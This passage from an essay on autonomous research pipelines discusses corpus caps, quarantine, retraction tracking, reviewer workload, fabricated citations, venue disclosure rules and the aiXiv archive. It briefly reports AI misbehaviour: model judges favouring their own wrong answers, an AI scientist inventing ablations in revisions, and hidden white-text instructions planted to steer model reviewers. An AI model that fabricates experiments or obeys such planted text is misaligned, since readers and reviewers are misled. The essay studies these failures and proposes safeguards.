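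**Labels.** Chauhan proposes a "corpus card" that lists a system's sources, its share of null results, how it handles retractions and whether its own papers can return to the corpus. A label on each paper would be a natural addition, since a cap or quarantine can't be applied without identifying which papers the pipeline wrote. It seems better to let the search software use the label but keep it out of the model's prompt, because the label could help a model recognise its own papers, and model judges tend to favour their own wrong answers when they recognise them.

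A cap on the pipeline's own papers has to apply to the passages in the prompt, because limiting their share of the whole corpus wouldn't do much. If the pipeline wrote only 50 of the 1,000 papers in a corpus, all on its current topic, one search could still return ten of its own. Even a limit of one passage in ten may be too high, given how much effect a single self-authored article had in Druck and Smith's simulations. A stricter rule would exclude the pipeline's own papers while it proposes conjectures and let it search them only afterwards, to see whether it has already tried the idea. That could reduce repetition, but it might also lose the benefit that AgentRxiv's agents seemed to get from earlier papers.

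**Quarantine.** Under Chauhan's example corpus card, generated reports stay out of retrieval until a person has audited them. Requiring a replication instead would save human time. In the earlier calculation with 1,000 hypotheses, 80 of 125 positive findings were true. If every finding must pass a second independent test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, 64 true findings and about two false ones remain, so the share that are true rises from 64% to 97%. If faulty code raises the second test's false-positive rate to 30%, that share is 83%. The second test should therefore start from the conjecture and use new code instead of rerunning the old code.

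The second test requires 125 more experiments and excludes from the corpus the 16 true findings that fail it. That seems worthwhile for a pipeline that will build on whatever it stores.

The best evidence for human approval comes from data-to-paper, but it concerns expert comments made during the analysis. Someone who only approves or rejects a finished paper has much less information and can't correct the code. If a person has 30 minutes per paper, it is probably better to spend them on the experimental plan and the code than on the prose.

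**Withdrawal.** A pipeline also has to deal with papers it already admitted. Language models can't be relied on to notice retractions. Chauhan cites a study in which ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted articles on stem cells in their answers. He proposes a score for papers,

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all papers cited as support)

with the denominator set to 1 if a paper cites nothing as support. A paper with one such retracted source among 20 scores 0.95. If it adds 20 more sound references, it scores 0.975, even if its main argument still depends on the retracted paper. Software can compute the score from public databases, but the score treats every reference as equally important.

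It also covers only direct citations. If paper B relies on retracted paper A, and C relies on B without citing A, C can still have a perfect score. To find papers like C, the pipeline needs a record of which claims depend on which others.

Citations are a poor substitute for such a record. Suppose five later papers cite each paper, but only one of them depends on it (both figures are invented). Following citations forward for three rounds can lead to 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 papers, while following dependence leads to three. A rule that withdrew all 155 would remove 152 papers that don't depend on the original. OpenAI had an easier case when it withdrew three of its mathematics manuscripts, since the sign error clearly affected all three. For an empirical paper, marking the dependent claims and testing them again would make more sense.

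### When papers arrive every two hours

The output of the Fully Automated Research System (FARS) suggests how many papers reviewers may face. According to Yang and colleagues, FARS wrote 100 papers in 228 hours in February 2026, at an average cost of $1,040 each. That is a paper every two hours and 17 minutes, and about $104,000 in total. The system kept running, and *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) gives a later total of more than 166 papers in more than 417 hours, or about 17 days.

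If three reviewers each spent four hours on every paper (an invented but plausible figure), reviewing 166 papers would take 1,992 hours, about a year of full-time work for one person. Volunteers eventually wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers, but this was for a single public demonstration, and a pipeline that runs all year could not attract that much attention.

*AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* describes software that helps people monitor such a collection and decide which papers an expert should read first. The software was developed with the first 103 FARS papers and their scores from PaperReview.ai, a review service. Prioritizing papers is a sensible use of limited time, but a ranking based on review scores repeats the reviewer's mistakes. A paper with a high score and an invented ablation could easily go unchecked.

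A random sample avoids this problem. If 30% of the papers have a serious fault that an expert would recognise from the logs and code, the chance that the expert finds no faulty paper among ten chosen at random is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. At 12 hours per paper, checking ten takes 120 hours instead of 1,992. The sample shows whether the collection is safe to use as a corpus, though not which of the other papers are faulty.

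FARS can be audited this way because it published its code and intermediate files with the papers. One of the better arguments for releasing machine-written papers openly is that people can study a system's ordinary output, including the papers its developers might have preferred to leave out.

### Fabricated references in published papers

Human reviewers miss invented references, even though these are among the easiest faults to check for. Chauhan reports that GPTZero, a company that makes AI detectors, found 100 fabricated citations in 51 papers that NeurIPS had accepted in 2025, and more than 50 in submissions to ICLR 2026. NeurIPS accepted roughly 5,000 papers that year, so about 1% of them had at least one fabricated citation.

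As far as anyone knows, most of these papers didn't come from autonomous pipelines. One false reference suggests that the authors hadn't read everything they cited, though it doesn't mean that the paper's results are false. It also creates a false lead for a pipeline that follows references to find more papers.

The check works on millions of papers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes an audit by Columbia University researchers of 2.5 million papers and 126 million references. Their software looked up each reference's identifier and compared the record with the citation. If the two didn't match, it searched four databases for the cited work. It classified the reference as fabricated if none of the databases had the work, and as an error if the work existed under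 a different identifier.

The software had a precision of 91%, so about nine of every 100 flagged references were false alarms. A person should therefore check each flag before a journal accuses anyone, but this takes minutes and is needed only for the flagged references. A conference could screen every submission this way.

However, the check doesn't show whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it. XCIENTIST's stored quotations are more useful for this, but a person or program still has to compare each quotation with the claim.

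### What conferences, journals and arXiv require

Most venues don't accept a language model as an author. arXiv and *Nature* adopted this rule in January 2023 because an author has to be able to take responsibility for the work. The people who submit a paper are responsible for all of it, including anything a model wrote.

The rules on disclosure vary more:

- *Nature* requires authors to document the use of a language model in the methods section, but not for copy-editing.
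- ICLR's rules for 2026 required authors to disclose any use of a language model and made failure to do so a possible reason for rejection without review.
- NeurIPS required a description in 2025 only if the model was an important, original or non-standard part of the method.
- ICML banned model-written text in 2023 unless it was part of the experiments, and later allowed authors to use such tools.

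A paper written entirely by a pipeline might therefore need prominent disclosure at one conference and little disclosure at another, depending on how the organisers interpret "part of the method".

arXiv has also restricted what it accepts. Since late October 2025, its computer-science section has required review articles and position papers to pass peer review elsewhere first, because language models had made them so easy to produce. This affects pipelines without a test stage most, since a paper based only on retrieved passages will often be a review or an argument. A machine-written paper with an experiment in it faces no such barrier, even if the experiment never took place.

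Disclosure rules take almost no human time, but they depend on people being honest. In the ICML experiment on reviewing, many reviewers seem to have ignored the ban on language models. Authors have even more reason to keep quiet if they expect disclosure to count against them. Asking for code and logs takes more work, but it also works on people who don't disclose. Given Luo and colleagues' audit, requiring code and logs would probably be more useful than requiring disclosure.

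### A separate archive for machine-written papers

Some researchers think the restrictions go too far. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *aiXiv* that good machine-written research has no suitable place to be published, because journals are reluctant to accept it and preprint servers don't check quality. They also argue that bans on machine authorship discourage people from acknowledging how much of the work a model did. At least one example supports this view. According to Yang and colleagues, ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, accepted a paper by Zochi, a system from the company Intology, and the paper ranked in the top 8.2% of submissions.

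aiXiv is their alternative, an archive for papers and research proposals from both people and AI systems. Language models review each submission, with help from a literature search, and the author can revise and resubmit it. Five models then vote, and the archive publishes the work if at least three accept it. Each accepted submission gets a permanent identifier and a statement of which model and which person it came from. Software also looks for hidden instructions to the reviewers, such as white text that tells a model to write only praise.

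The vote is better than a single model reviewer, though perhaps not by much. If each model judges 66% of papers correctly and their errors are independent, a majority of five is right 78% of the time. If 10% of submissions are sound, 28% of accepted papers will be sound, compared with 18% for a single reviewer. The actual benefit is probably smaller, because model reviewers tend to agree with each other. aiXiv also sets its standard for papers at about the level of a workshop.

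Zhang and colleagues report that review and revision greatly improve submissions. That may be true of the writing and the plans, but revisions can also add invented ablations, as the revisions by Jr. AI Scientist often did. An archive that asks for revisions should therefore also ask for the logs of any new experiment.

The case for restriction is mostly that machine-written papers take up other people's time. An author can submit one for about the price of running the pipeline, but reviewers, readers and anyone who later builds on it have to spend time finding its mistakes. A separate archive spares conferences much of this work, since nobody has to volunteer to review its papers. Later readers still have to find the mistakes, and the permanent identifier makes a weak paper look like any other citable source.

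A separate archive for pipeline-written papers seems better than a ban or unrestricted submission to the usual venues. A ban gives people a reason to hide where a paper came from, which makes every later check harder. If the archive labels its papers, a pipeline can exclude them all with one setting, and researchers can study them as a group. This works only if search software can read the label and the label stays with the paper when somebody copies it to another site. The archive should also require the code and logs, which take almost no effort to upload and make later checks far more accurate.
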